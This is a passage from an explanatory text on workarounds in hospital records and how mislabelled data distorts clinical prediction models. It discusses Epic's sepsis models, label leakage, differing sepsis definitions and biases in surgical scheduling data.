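Functional and data adjustments were the most common workarounds. Zaheri and colleagues scored each workaround from 1 to 4 by how much of the misaligned information it preserved, and functional adjustments tended to score best. But the score doesn't measure the damage to a field that people use for something else. The researchers mention the "allergic" box as a creative way to preserve data integrity. Ticking it did preserve the guest's preference, but a caterer who counted the ticks would prepare for allergies that guests don't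 have.

The paper measures how consistently each participant used workarounds in a program. For each of the three kinds of record, it takes the five records the participant met and calculates the share in which that person used his or her most common type of workaround. The score is the average of the three shares. Someone who used the same type for four of the five records of one kind, and for all five of each of the others, would score (0.8 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.93. The paper reports that 88.1% of the scores were 1 and the rest were at least 0.87. There should be 45 scores, one for each participant in each program, but no whole number out of 45 gives 88.1%. Thirty-seven out of 42 does, so three scores may be missing. In a survey afterwards, 14 of the 15 participants agreed that they had used the same workaround for similar difficulties.

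This is fairly good evidence that a person who finds a workaround will keep using it. It is weaker evidence that a field acquires a stable new meaning, because the score measures only the type of workaround. Someone who repurposed a different field each time would still score 1. Participants also worked alone, so the experiment can't show whether colleagues would settle on one convention. They got faster as they met more records of the same kind, but some of that improvement may have come from general practice with the program.

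The researchers recruited a small sample through their own network. Of the 17 recruits, two of whom took part only in a pilot, 14 had a background in computer science, and people who design forms may be unusually willing to reinterpret them. More than half of the records didn't fit the form, a rate that would be unacceptable in real use. So the experiment can't show how often workarounds happen at work. The researchers also acknowledge that participants may have tried harder because they knew they were being studied.

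### Barcodes on doorjambs

In 2008, Koppel and colleagues published a field study of hospital systems in which nurses scan barcodes on a patient's wristband and on the medication to check that the right patient gets the right drug. According to Alter's summary, they found 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause. Staff attached copies of patients' barcodes to computer carts, doorjambs and the rings on nurses' belts, and carried several patients' prescanned drugs on one cart. The causes included crinkled labels, failing batteries, and wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked.

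These figures count kinds of workaround, so they don't show how often nurses used them, and hospitals may have better scanners now. But a workaround has the same effect on the data whatever the scanner. The entry "wristband scanned" officially means that a nurse checked the patient in the bed. If the nurse instead scanned a copy of the barcode on the doorjamb, the entry means only that someone scanned that patient's barcode nearby.

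### Looking for workarounds in logs

Many systems keep an event log, which records what happened in each case, when, and often who did it. The events of one case in time order form a trace. Wolf and colleagues describe conformance checking as automatically comparing such traces with a model of the prescribed process.

For example, suppose a hospital requires five steps: order the drug, verify the order, scan the wristband, scan the drug, give the drug. One nurse's trace has all five, but she scanned the wristband last. A program lines up the two sequences with as few mismatches as it can:

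| Prescribed step | Logged step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order drug | Order drug | Match |
| Verify order | Verify order | Match |
| Scan wristband | (nothing) | Missing |
| Scan drug | Scan drug | Match |
| Give drug | Give drug | Match |
| (nothing) | Scan wristband | Extra |

The trace has two mismatches. With no steps in common, it would have ten (five missing and five extra), so a common measure of fit gives it a score of 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The program can't distinguish between a nurse who was treating an emergency, one who forgot the scan and one who always works this way. If she scans the copy on the doorjamb at the right moment, all five steps match and the trace scores a perfect 1.

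Conformance checking also needs a model of the correct process, and many departments don't have a detailed one. Researchers at Utrecht University developed SWORD (semi-automated workaround detection) to look for unusual cases without such a model. *SWORD Extractor*, by Van der Waal, van de Weerd and Reijers, presents a tool that guides users through the method and requires little technical knowledge.

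SWORD has 22 patterns, such as a step that takes unusually long or involves unusually many people. Thirteen of them can reveal kinds of workaround that nobody has described yet. For most of these, the software calculates how many standard deviations a case is from the average. If emergency visits lasted 5 hours on average with a standard deviation of 4, a 73-hour visit would score (73 − 5) / 4 = 17 and rank near the top. An expert then judges which of the highest-ranking cases contain workarounds.

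The Utrecht researchers tried nine of the patterns on one week of data from two departments of a Dutch university hospital, with 341 emergency visits and 31 stays on a ward. Interviews with one doctor from each department, about 90 minutes each, confirmed 11 types of workaround. Some emergency visits seemed to last over three days, though patients always leave within 24 hours. Staff had sent these patients home, but the software kept their visits open until someone entered certain checks, even irrelevant ones. When the department was busy, staff marked such patients "Administrative" and moved them to a field called "Somewhere else", meant for people having a scan, for example. At weekends, staff also admitted some new patients through the emergency department just to get them a patient number. A count of emergency visits would include these patients even though they never went there.

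SWORD found many workarounds while taking little of the doctors' time, but nobody knows how many it missed. Its rankings also work best for rare workarounds, because a practice that everyone follows becomes the average. On the support desk, 300 of the 800 resolved tickets closed after 72 hours of silence, so none of them would look unusual. A chart of how long tickets had been silent when they closed would work better, because it would have a spike at exactly 72 hours. The Utrecht team's similar chart of when emergency staff entered orders had a tall bar just before a shift change at eight in the evening.

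Deep learning can automate more of the search. *Machine learning in business process management* (2024) describes a 2022 method that uses two neural networks. An autoencoder, which learns to compress cases and rebuild them, filters out noisy ones. A convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, then assigns the remaining cases to types of workaround. The convolutional network needs labelled examples to learn from, and no suitable set existed, so the developers inserted artificial workarounds of seven types into a real log. The network recognised many of them, but this test does not show whether it would find the workarounds that nurses invent.

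### A log is also a record

A more basic problem with all of these methods is that log entries are records like any others, so they can have working meanings too.

Khan, Huda and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Knowledge-Centric Process Mining*, examined a hospital's log of about 1,000 cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under medical guidelines, patients should get intravenous antibiotics within an hour of the emergency department's sepsis assessment. In the log, 58.5% of cases broke this rule. Khan and colleagues think the recorded times are probably wrong, perhaps because nurses enter them late. They present no evidence for this, and many patients may really have waited too long.

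If a nurse assesses a patient at 10:00, gives antibiotics at 10:40 and can't get to a computer to record them until 11:20, the log may show a delay of 80 minutes when the real delay was 40. Late entries can also hide a violation. If she records the 10:00 assessment at 10:30, gives the antibiotics at 11:15 and records them at 11:20, the log shows a delay of 50 minutes instead of 75. So the true share of late treatments could be lower or higher than 58.5%, and the timestamps alone can't show which.

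It helps to store the time of an event separately from the time someone entered it. The Utrecht hospital did this for measurements such as heart rate, but staff still had to enter the event time, and the researchers note that people who can't remember it often round to midnight. A better check would be a source that doesn't rely on memory, such as a drug cabinet that records when it opens or an observer with a watch.

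Names in a log can be wrong as well. Alter cites many reports of people who log in once and let their colleagues use the same session, so the log may list one nurse for work that three nurses did. Other workarounds don't appear in the log. The Utrecht researchers knew from interviews that nurses sometimes phoned the pharmacy to ask whether a prescription had arrived instead of looking it up, so the system recorded neither a call nor a lookup.

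## When a training label means something other than its name

An analyst can ask a nurse what a puzzling entry in a hospital's log means, but a model trained on the log has only the entries. The model learns to predict what staff will write down, and its developers usually name the prediction after the condition the entry is supposed to record.

### What the model learns

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate which patients have a certain condition. For patients with characteristics x, such as their age, ward and test results, let p(x) be the chance that a patient meets the official definition. Let s(x) be the chance that staff record a true case as a case, and c(x) the chance that they record a non-case as no case. A patient can get a positive label in two ways. Either she has the condition and staff record it, which has probability s(x)p(x), or she doesn't have it and they record it anyway,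 which has probability (1 − c(x))(1 − p(x)). The chance of a positive label is the sum:

r(x) = s(x)p(x) + (1 − c(x))(1 − p(x))

A model that learns well from these labels will estimate r(x), and people will read the result as p(x).

For example, two wards each treat 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the condition, so the true rate on both is 10%. Neither ward records false cases, so c(x) is 1 and the second half of the formula disappears. Ward A's staff record 90% of their cases. Ward B's staff record only 40%, because they enter the condition only if it was the main reason for the stay. A model whose only input is the ward learns a risk of 0.9 × 10% = 9% for Ward A and 0.4 × 10% = 4% for Ward B. If the hospital sends a specialist to every patient with a predicted risk above 5%, she will see all the patients on Ward A and none on Ward B.

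As with the support tickets, a test on held-out data (records that developers kept out of the training) can't reveal the problem, because those records carry the same kind of labels. The model predicts 4% for Ward B, and 4% of the held-out patients there have a positive label, so the prediction looks perfect. More data would only make the 4% more precise. A model that predicted the true 10% for both wards would do worse on the test, because it would appear to overstate Ward B's risk by a factor of 2.5. To find the problem, someone has to collect evidence from outside the ward's own entries. If a doctor examined 200 randomly chosen patients on Ward B, including those with a negative label, she would expect to find about 20 cases where the records show 8.

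Under-recording does less harm when it is uniform. If s and c are the same for everyone, the formula becomes r(x) = (s + c − 1)p(x) + (1 − c), which rises with p(x) as long as s + c is more than 1. The percentages are wrong, but the patients stay in the right order, so a hospital that only wants to visit its ten riskiest patients can still use the list. When recording differs between groups, the order can change as well. If Ward B's true rate were 20%, twice Ward A's, the model would learn 8% for Ward B and still rank it below Ward A, at 9%.

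The best-known example comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helped health systems choose patients for extra care. Its label was the cost of a patient's care, which the health systems took as a measure of how ill the patient was. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm's developers chose cost as the label themselves, while the labels in sepsis models have also depended on other people's recording habits.

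### What "sepsis" can mean in a database

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection makes its organs fail. No validated test can confirm it, as Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) point out in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, so no hospital database has a column with the true answer. Researchers and regulators instead use rules that a computer can apply to patients' records. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three such rules to the same 198,494 visits to hospitals in the north-eastern United States:

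| Definition | What the records must show | Main use | Visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | A culture, antibiotics and a rise of at least two points on an organ-failure score | Research and model development | 5,832 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | A culture, sustained antibiotics and organ dysfunction | Public health surveillance | 3,881 |
| SEP-1 | Two or more signs of body-wide inflammation, with organ dysfunction | Reports on hospitals' quality of care | 2,366 |

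A culture is a laboratory test for microbes in blood or another body fluid. All three sepsis definitions are official. Sepsis-3 is an international consensus, the Adult Sepsis Event comes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and SEP-1 comes from the agency that runs Medicare. The same hospitals can truthfully report about two and a half times as many cases under Sepsis-3 as under SEP-1.

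Developers have also used billing codes and the time of treatment as sepsis labels. A sepsis code shows that someone put sepsis on the bill, and because departments and hospitals bill differently, they can resemble Wards A and B. The code doesn't show when the sepsis began. A developer can instead use the time a clinician ordered antibiotics or a test, but that is when the clinician acted on a suspicion.

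Even studies that cite the same definition can use different labels. Under Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues count sepsis as starting at the first culture or antibiotics. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, count it as starting when the organ-failure score rises. Suppose a doctor orders a culture at 10:00 and antibiotics at 11:00, and a kidney test raises the score at 15:00. A warning at 13:00 is three hours late by the first method and two hours early by the second.

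### How Epic labelled its first model

Epic Systems sells medical record software to more than half of American hospitals. Its first sepsis model gave each inpatient a score from 0 to 100, updated throughout the stay, based on data such as vital signs, laboratory results and medications. Karandeep Singh, who later helped test the model, explains its label in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted a stay as sepsis if the hospital had billed it as sepsis, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. So the model learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed would probably have been labelled as not having it.

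Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Singh and others at Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and got 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). They labelled a patient as septic if she met the surveillance criteria or had a diagnosis code along with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction.

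At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays. Only 843 of them, about one in eight, involved sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 cases, two-thirds of the total. In Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to screen broadly, and had not tuned the model first, as a hospital should. The company added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

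The reply about thresholds is fair regarding the number of alerts, since a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, though it would have missed more cases. But the AUROC covers every possible threshold, so changing the threshold could not have raised it above 0.63. The 183 patients are a real benefit if the alerts would have changed their care, but the hospital would have had to check about 38 flagged stays for each of them.

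Singh blames the label for the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's, saying that Epic used a different definition but its analysis wasn't wrong. The label probably explains part of the gap but can't easily explain all of it, because the first model's results vary about as much between hospitals that use the same definition. Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, used billing codes at five Colorado hospitals and got 0.73, well below Epic's best figure with the same kind of label. When researchers later tested the model against Sepsis-3 in four health systems, it scored from 0.65 to 0.84. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common.

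### Warnings that came after the doctors

Bennett and colleagues also noticed that, in their hospitals, the model typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after staff had first drawn blood for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. By then the hospitals' existing sepsis programme might already have identified some of the patients.

Machine-learning researchers call this label leakage. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders a culture and antibiotics. The model uses those orders as inputs, so its score jumps at 10:15. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 10:55. An evaluation that uses every score before 10:55 counts this as a 40-minute warning, but the doctor already suspected sepsis and learned nothing from the score.

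Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered for Epic's first model. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and used the highest score in each stay up to a cut-off. Their strictest test left out every score after the first sign that a clinician might be treating sepsis (antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test). In 85% of the sepsis stays, at least one of these signs came before the patient met the formal criteria.

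| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

(The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes the 0.87 as correctly identifying high-risk patients 87% of the time. That misreads the AUROC, which compares pairs of patients. At the hospital's threshold the model flagged 79% of the cases.)

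The definition of sepsis is the same in all three rows, so the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 comes from timing. The strictest test stops earlier in the stay, which gave the model less information of every kind and also removed the clues in clinicians' orders. Staff had typically placed 22 orders for septic patients by the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 by the time the patients met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used no clinicians' orders, only things like vital signs, nurses' scores and past visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If the general loss of information lowered the AUROC of Epic's model by about the same 0.09, the remaining 0.06 of its 0.15 drop would be due to its dependence on what clinicians did. This is a rough estimate, since the two models differ in other ways.

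Epic's training label may still have contributed indirectly. If a developer defines the onset of sepsis as the moment treatment starts, signs that treatment is about to start or has just started become excellent predictors. Nobody outside Epic could retrain the model with a different onset time to see whether the problem would shrink, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

Ostermayer and colleagues found similar timing in two Houston emergency departments, using the Sepsis-3 definition to label sepsis. The first model raised an alert in 7,183 visits. The patient had sepsis at some point during 31% of those visits, but it began within six hours after the alert in only 8%. About half of the septic patients who triggered an alert did so after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning was zero minutes. Some of the delay may have come from the staff's routine rather than the score,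 because the alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart.

In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), Epic responded to the Michigan study by saying that other organisations had found benefits from using the same model. One had seen the odds of death from sepsis fall by 44%, and patients had received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Better outcomes would matter more than any AUROC. But Dutta and colleagues point out that the mortality study compared patients before and after the hospital introduced the alerts, and used billing codes to decide who had sepsis. If staff became more alert to sepsis, they may have started coding milder cases as sepsis.

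In a made-up example, a hospital codes 100 patients as septic before the alerts, and 20 of them die. Afterwards it codes 100 similar patients, of whom 20 die, plus 50 milder cases, of whom 2 die. The odds of death fall 31%, from 20:80 to 22:128, though the alerts haven't saved anyone. The actual study may have found a real benefit, and a change in coding wouldn't explain the faster antibiotics. But the 44% is still weak evidence, because the meaning of the label could have changed at the same time as the care.

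### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. In *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review), the company said it had switched to the Sepsis-3 definition, which didn't exist when it developed the first model. It also replaced the original weighted sum of risk factors with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can train the new model on their own past patients.

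Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 visits to four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. They labelled 7,401 visits as sepsis under Sepsis-3 and ignored any score produced after a patient met the definition. They then chose a threshold for each system that would catch 60% of the cases.

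| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old model ran in the background on the same patients and scored between 0.65 and 0.84, so the new one is clearly better. It is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the new label, because Epic changed the label, the algorithm and the training data together. The researchers also tested both versions against Sepsis-3, which only the new one had been trained on.

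Late warnings are mostly no longer a problem. The second row of the table leaves out scores after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, and the AUROC hardly falls. Half of the correct warnings at Michigan came at least seven hours before clinicians acted, though at Emory the median lead was only 1.4 hours. Dutta and colleagues also conclude that the new model's performance doesn't fall significantly when they use only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. But their own results under Sepsis-3 fit poorly with this conclusion, because the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for scores before the first lactate order.

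The hospitals still differ widely in the score needed to catch 60% of cases. It was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so staff who move between the two would have to relearn what a high score is. Michigan's figure also leaves out 30% of its sepsis cases. The new model is unreliable in the first hour until a blood count comes back, so on Epic's advice the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that hour without one. A better definition wouldn't remove this limitation, which comes from the model and the speed of the laboratory.

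In August 2025, Epic counted 95 health care organisations using the new model and more than 100 still using the old one.

### One model against three definitions

The study by Dutta and colleagues isolates the effect of the definition better than any comparison between hospitals. They trained the new model on about 250,000 visits labelled with Sepsis-3, then ran it for more than five months without showing clinicians the scores. They then compared the same scores with each of the three definitions.

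| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Median hours from arrival to onset | 4.1 | 5.8 | 1.7 |

Changing only the definition moved the AUROC by 0.09, nearly as much as the 0.10 gap between the best and worst of the four health systems above. If one vendor reports 0.94 and another reports 0.85, they might be using the same model with different definitions.

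Which definition the model does best on depends on the measure. The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average share of flagged patients who have the condition, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Dutta and colleagues put Sepsis-3 first because it has the highest value. But the measure tends to be higher for common conditions, and a model that guessed would score about 0.03 on Sepsis-3 and 0.01 on SEP-1. The model scored about 8 times the guessing score on Sepsis-3, 13 times on SEP-1 and 6 times on the Adult Sepsis Event.

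It's odd that the model has a higher AUROC on a definition it never trained on. One possible reason is that SEP-1's clock starts latest, so the model has more information. Another may be that SEP-1 relies on vital signs and organ tests, which are among the model's inputs. The study didn't test either explanation.

The choice of definition matters most to a hospital that buys the model to improve a particular statistic. Dutta and colleagues note that a proposed national measure of hospital mortality uses the Adult Sepsis Event, the definition on which the model performed worst. A hospital could choose the model for its AUROC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and then find that it helps less with the cases regulators use to judge the hospital.

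### Why most alerts are false

Even where the new model did best, most of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis. The main reason is that sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth, the threshold that caught 60% of cases also flagged about 4% of the patients without sepsis, and 1.8% of the patients in the analysis had it. Out of 10,000 patients, 180 have sepsis and the model flags 108 of them. It also flags 393 of the other 9,820. That makes 501 flagged patients, of whom 22% have sepsis. (Wong and colleagues report 20%, because the 4% is rounded.)

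If 6.4% of MetroHealth's patients had sepsis, as in Oregon, and the model made errors at the same rates, it would flag 384 septic patients and 374 others, and 51% of its alerts would be right. Both calculations use the same label and model. A perfect definition of sepsis wouldn't make sepsis more common, so hospitals would still need a quick way for a nurse to check each alert. The model could also become more selective. Wong and colleagues found that the newer version roughly doubled the old version's share of correct alerts.

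### Counting patients or counting predictions

Epic's new sepsis model scores a patient every 15 minutes, or about 96 times a day. Most evaluations of such models keep only each patient's highest score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared that method with evaluating every score, using 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The model had no local training, and clinicians did not see its scores.

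The patient-level analysis used each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. The prediction-level analysis was closer to what a clinician on duty would experience. Every hour, it took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. Averaged over the stay, the AUROC was 0.62. The share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% in the patient-level analysis to 4% in the prediction-level analysis, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

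The model, the patients and the definition of sepsis were the same in both analyses, so the difference came entirely from how the researchers counted. For septic patients, the patient-level method includes only the hours just before they fell ill, using an onset time known only afterward. A false alarm on Monday isn't counted if the patient becomes septic on Wednesday. Patients without sepsis also tended to go home within hours, which left them little time to trigger an alert.

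Hospitals often mute further alerts temporarily after the first one, to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, close to guessing. If an alert goes off at 10:00 and the patient becomes septic at 19:00, the alert is an hour too early to count. It also silences every other alert until 18:00, during the hours when warnings would have been most useful. The hospital's settings contribute to this failure as much as the model does.

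Other researchers got much better results for single predictions. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis in the next 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for the next eight hours. Local training could explain some of the difference, and so could the method, because Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay. Scores and sepsis are both more common early in a stay, so pooling all hours raises a model's AUROC if it can tell new arrivals from patients who have been there for days.

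The studies also label sepsis differently. Tuttle and colleagues say they used Sepsis-3, the definition Epic trained the model on. But they measured organ failure with qSOFA, a short bedside version of the score that Wong and Dutta and their colleagues used in full. Two hospitals that report results "under Sepsis-3" may therefore have counted different patients. Measuring how much this matters would require running both versions of the score on the same records.

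### Sepsis that nobody suspected

Epic said in 2021 that its model was meant to find harder-to-recognise patients whom staff might otherwise miss. These are also the patients the labels are most likely to leave out. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as septic only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient nobody suspected of having an infection is labelled negative, however ill she was. In the formula, s(x) is zero for her. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study couldn't include such cases.

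A sepsis label that records only the cases doctors recognised can make a model look better than it is. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis. Doctors recognise the 70 with typical symptoms, and the model's AUROC for them is 0.90. Doctors miss the other 30, who have unusual symptoms, and the model's AUROC for them is 0.60. Its AUROC for all 100 is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.81, but the evaluation will report about 0.90, because the 30 missed patients are counted among thousands of people without sepsis. Nobody knows whether the real numbers are similar.

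Alerts can also change the label. Suppose an alert leads a cautious doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose kidneys are failing from dehydration. The patient may then meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, and the alert will count as correct in the evaluation. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis was no more common after the new model was introduced than before. That is only partly reassuring, since all four health systems had already been using the old model's alerts. The silent test by Dutta and colleagues is better evidence because clinicians never saw the scores and so couldn't react to them. The AUROC was still 0.89.

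The usual way to check a doubtful label is to have physicians read the patients' charts. Physicians can disagree, as radiologists do about scans, and they can't find signs that nobody wrote down. The bigger difficulty is how many charts they would have to read. Dutta and colleagues checked their definitions against a random sample of 35 records. If those came from all the visits, about one would have been a case of sepsis. If one in 500 untreated patients had sepsis that everyone missed, a reviewer who read 35 untreated patients' charts would have a 93% chance of finding no cases. She would need to read about 1,500 to expect three. Reviewers could find missed cases with less reading by starting with the untreated patients who died or came back within a few days, as long as nobody mistook the rate among them for the rate in the whole hospital.

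## Two hospital AI projects observed from the inside

The researchers who tested Epic's sepsis models could study only a finished product. Two other groups sat in on hospital AI projects and watched people decide what a record should count as, or discover that a label didn't mean what they had assumed.

### Scheduling operations at a Canadian hospital

In *A Quality of Mercy Is Not Trained*, Bhardwaj and Faraj (2025) studied a hospital they call the Goodman, which was developing a scheduling system with a local company to reduce wasted operating-room time. The system was meant to predict how long each operation would take, warn of likely overruns and apply rules about which patients go first. The researchers attended 23 design and coordination meetings, shadowed the scheduling clerks for 82 hours, held 36 formal interviews and read 478 pages of design documents.

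Surgeons and the project's sponsors shaped the design, while clerks and nurses took no part in development. Several surgeons doubted that clerks had much to contribute, and one said, "They just fill the slots." But the clerks also interpreted surgeons' shorthand, looked for signs that a patient wasn't ready, remembered who tended to overbook or finish early, and rearranged the day when equipment failed.

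### Who counts as "Previously Cancelled"

The Goodman is a trauma centre, so an emergency can push a planned operation off the schedule. To make up for this, the system gave priority to patients marked "Previously Cancelled". But it counted only cancellations on the day of surgery, so patients whose operations were cancelled the night before, or earlier that week, got no priority. One clerk recalled a man who "chartered a plane to come in and got canceled" but didn't get the mark.

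Suppose one slot opens and two patients need the same operation. One lives ten minutes away, and the hospital cancelled her surgery at seven in the morning. The other had already flown in when the hospital cancelled his at eight the evening before. The system offers her the slot. More data won't change this, because the developers wrote the rule rather than having the system learn it. A test of whether the software applies the rule correctly would also find no error.

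English hospitals draw a similar line in their official statistics. NHS England's *Cancelled Operations Guidance* (2023) tells them to count an operation cancelled for non-clinical reasons as a last-minute cancellation only if they cancel on the day the patient was due to arrive, after arrival, or on the day of surgery. The hospital must then offer a new date within 28 days or pay for treatment elsewhere. A patient due in on Monday for surgery on Tuesday has this guarantee if the hospital phones to cancel on Monday, but not if it phones on Sunday. NHS England's *Cancelled Operations FAQ* (2023) accepts that hospitals may cancel in advance when an operation probably can't go ahead. BBC News' *'Thousands' hit by late-cancelled operations* reported, with figures from only about half of hospital trusts, that hospitals had cancelled tens of thousands of operations one to three days before admission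 in a single year. They did not have to count any of these in the official statistics.

Anyone can check a same-day rule, and it gives a hospital a reason to warn patients early. The clerks, however, distinguished cancellations that hardly affected a patient from those that wasted a long journey or childcare arrangements. Extending the rule to a week wouldn't capture that distinction, because it would help the man with the chartered plane but also give priority to a neighbour of the hospital who didn't mind waiting.

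Bhardwaj and Faraj don't report whether the clerks agreed about who deserved priority, so it's unclear whether the clerks shared a working meaning of "previously cancelled". The study also didn't test whether the clerks' decisions were fair. A clerk who uses her discretion to help a patient with a hard journey might also use it to help the patient who complains most.

### Codes that bring the right equipment

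The system would learn to predict the length of an operation from past operations. Each had a procedure code, which the surgeon had entered, and an actual duration. But the code also determined how staff equipped the room, and surgeons sometimes chose a code with a shorter average duration because it got them the equipment they wanted. A clerk said one surgeon always put down 2.5 hours and always took at least 3.5 or 4.

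A short estimate also makes it easier to fit an operation into the day. Dexter found in *Identification of systematic underestimation (bias) of case durations during case scheduling* that persistent underestimates came from slightly shortening the estimates for many cases to fit them into staffed hours, not from a few badly wrong estimates.

In a made-up example, 100 past operations have the same code. Eighty were the procedure the code names and took 150 minutes each. The other 20 were one surgeon's longer operations, which took 225 minutes each. The average is 165 minutes, so a model that predicts duration from the code alone will overestimate her colleagues' operations by 15 minutes and underestimate hers by 60.

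A model that is also given the surgeon's identity can learn to predict 225 minutes for her. Rosenthal, Perron and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of an Operative Case Length Prediction Model*, gave their model the average time for the same surgeon, hospital and combination of codes whenever they had at least five such cases. It could pick up a surgeon's coding habit without anyone explaining it. By contrast, *Generalisable prediction model of surgical case duration* (2025) deliberately left out surgeons' identities and hospitals' own codes so that its model would work in more places, which means the model can't learn one surgeon's habits.

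Knowing the surgeon helps less if she is inconsistent. If she uses the code correctly half the time, her average is 187.5 minutes, and the prediction will be 37.5 minutes too long or too short.

Hospitals can also ask surgeons to change what they enter. Wolters Kluwer's *Intervention with surgeons improves the accuracy of predicted operating room time* (2024) describes a study in which surgeons at three hospitals were urged not to alter the times their software predicted. The share of operations with altered times fell from 19.8% to 7.6%, and the share that ran close to schedule rose from 41.7% to 47.9%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed. At the Goodman, a surgeon who needs certain equipment would probably keep choosing the misleading code until the form included another way to request it.

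### Clocks that start at different times

The Goodman's specialties also timed operations differently. Some left preparation out of the recorded duration, and some left out anaesthesia. A specialty that always leaves out preparation records every operation as too short. Bhardwaj and Faraj call these differences noise in the training data, but a consistent error would not average out over many cases the way random noise tends to.

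Rosenthal and colleagues report that at their Philadelphia hospital, the median patient spent 39 minutes in the room before the procedure, 83 minutes having it and 17 minutes in the room afterwards. An operation with exactly those times would occupy the room for 139 minutes, but a specialty that leaves out preparation would record it as 100. A model trained on that specialty's records would predict 100 minutes, and testing it on more of the same records wouldn't reveal the error. If the hospital used the prediction to book three such operations in a row, the last would finish 117 minutes late.

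Adding the specialty as an input won't fix this, because the model will just learn to predict 139 minutes for one specialty and 100 for the other. The surgeon's identity could correct for a misleading procedure code because the recorded duration, which served as the label, was right. When the recorded duration leaves something out, the label has to be improved.

One solution is to define the label by events that every specialty shares. Rosenthal and colleagues predicted the time between the patient entering the room and leaving it. They still had to drop about 6% of cases with illogical times, because staff had clicked a button at the wrong moment or logged an event late. Late clicks that produced a plausible sequence presumably stayed in the data.

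A model may predict case durations poorly for one specialty because the specialty keeps unusual records or because its operations are hard to predict. *Development of Predictive Model of Surgical Case Durations Using Machine Learning Approach* reports larger errors for plastic surgery than for ophthalmology, and explains that plastic surgeons may have to change their plans during an operation. An analyst could distinguish the two causes by comparing a specialty's recorded durations with the times its patients entered and left the room.

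Bhardwaj and Faraj conclude that scheduling has no stable ground truth. This is convincing for decisions about which patients should go first, which no measurement can settle. Administrators mainly wanted to treat the patients who had waited longest, while a nurse manager asked whether someone who had waited almost a year should really go before someone with cancer. But the length of an operation can be measured, and predicting it can help patients even when records are imperfect. *Artificial Intelligence in Operating Room Management* describes a 2021 randomised trial with 683 patients in which a model predicted durations more accurately and patients waited less.

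### Five radiology tools at an American hospital

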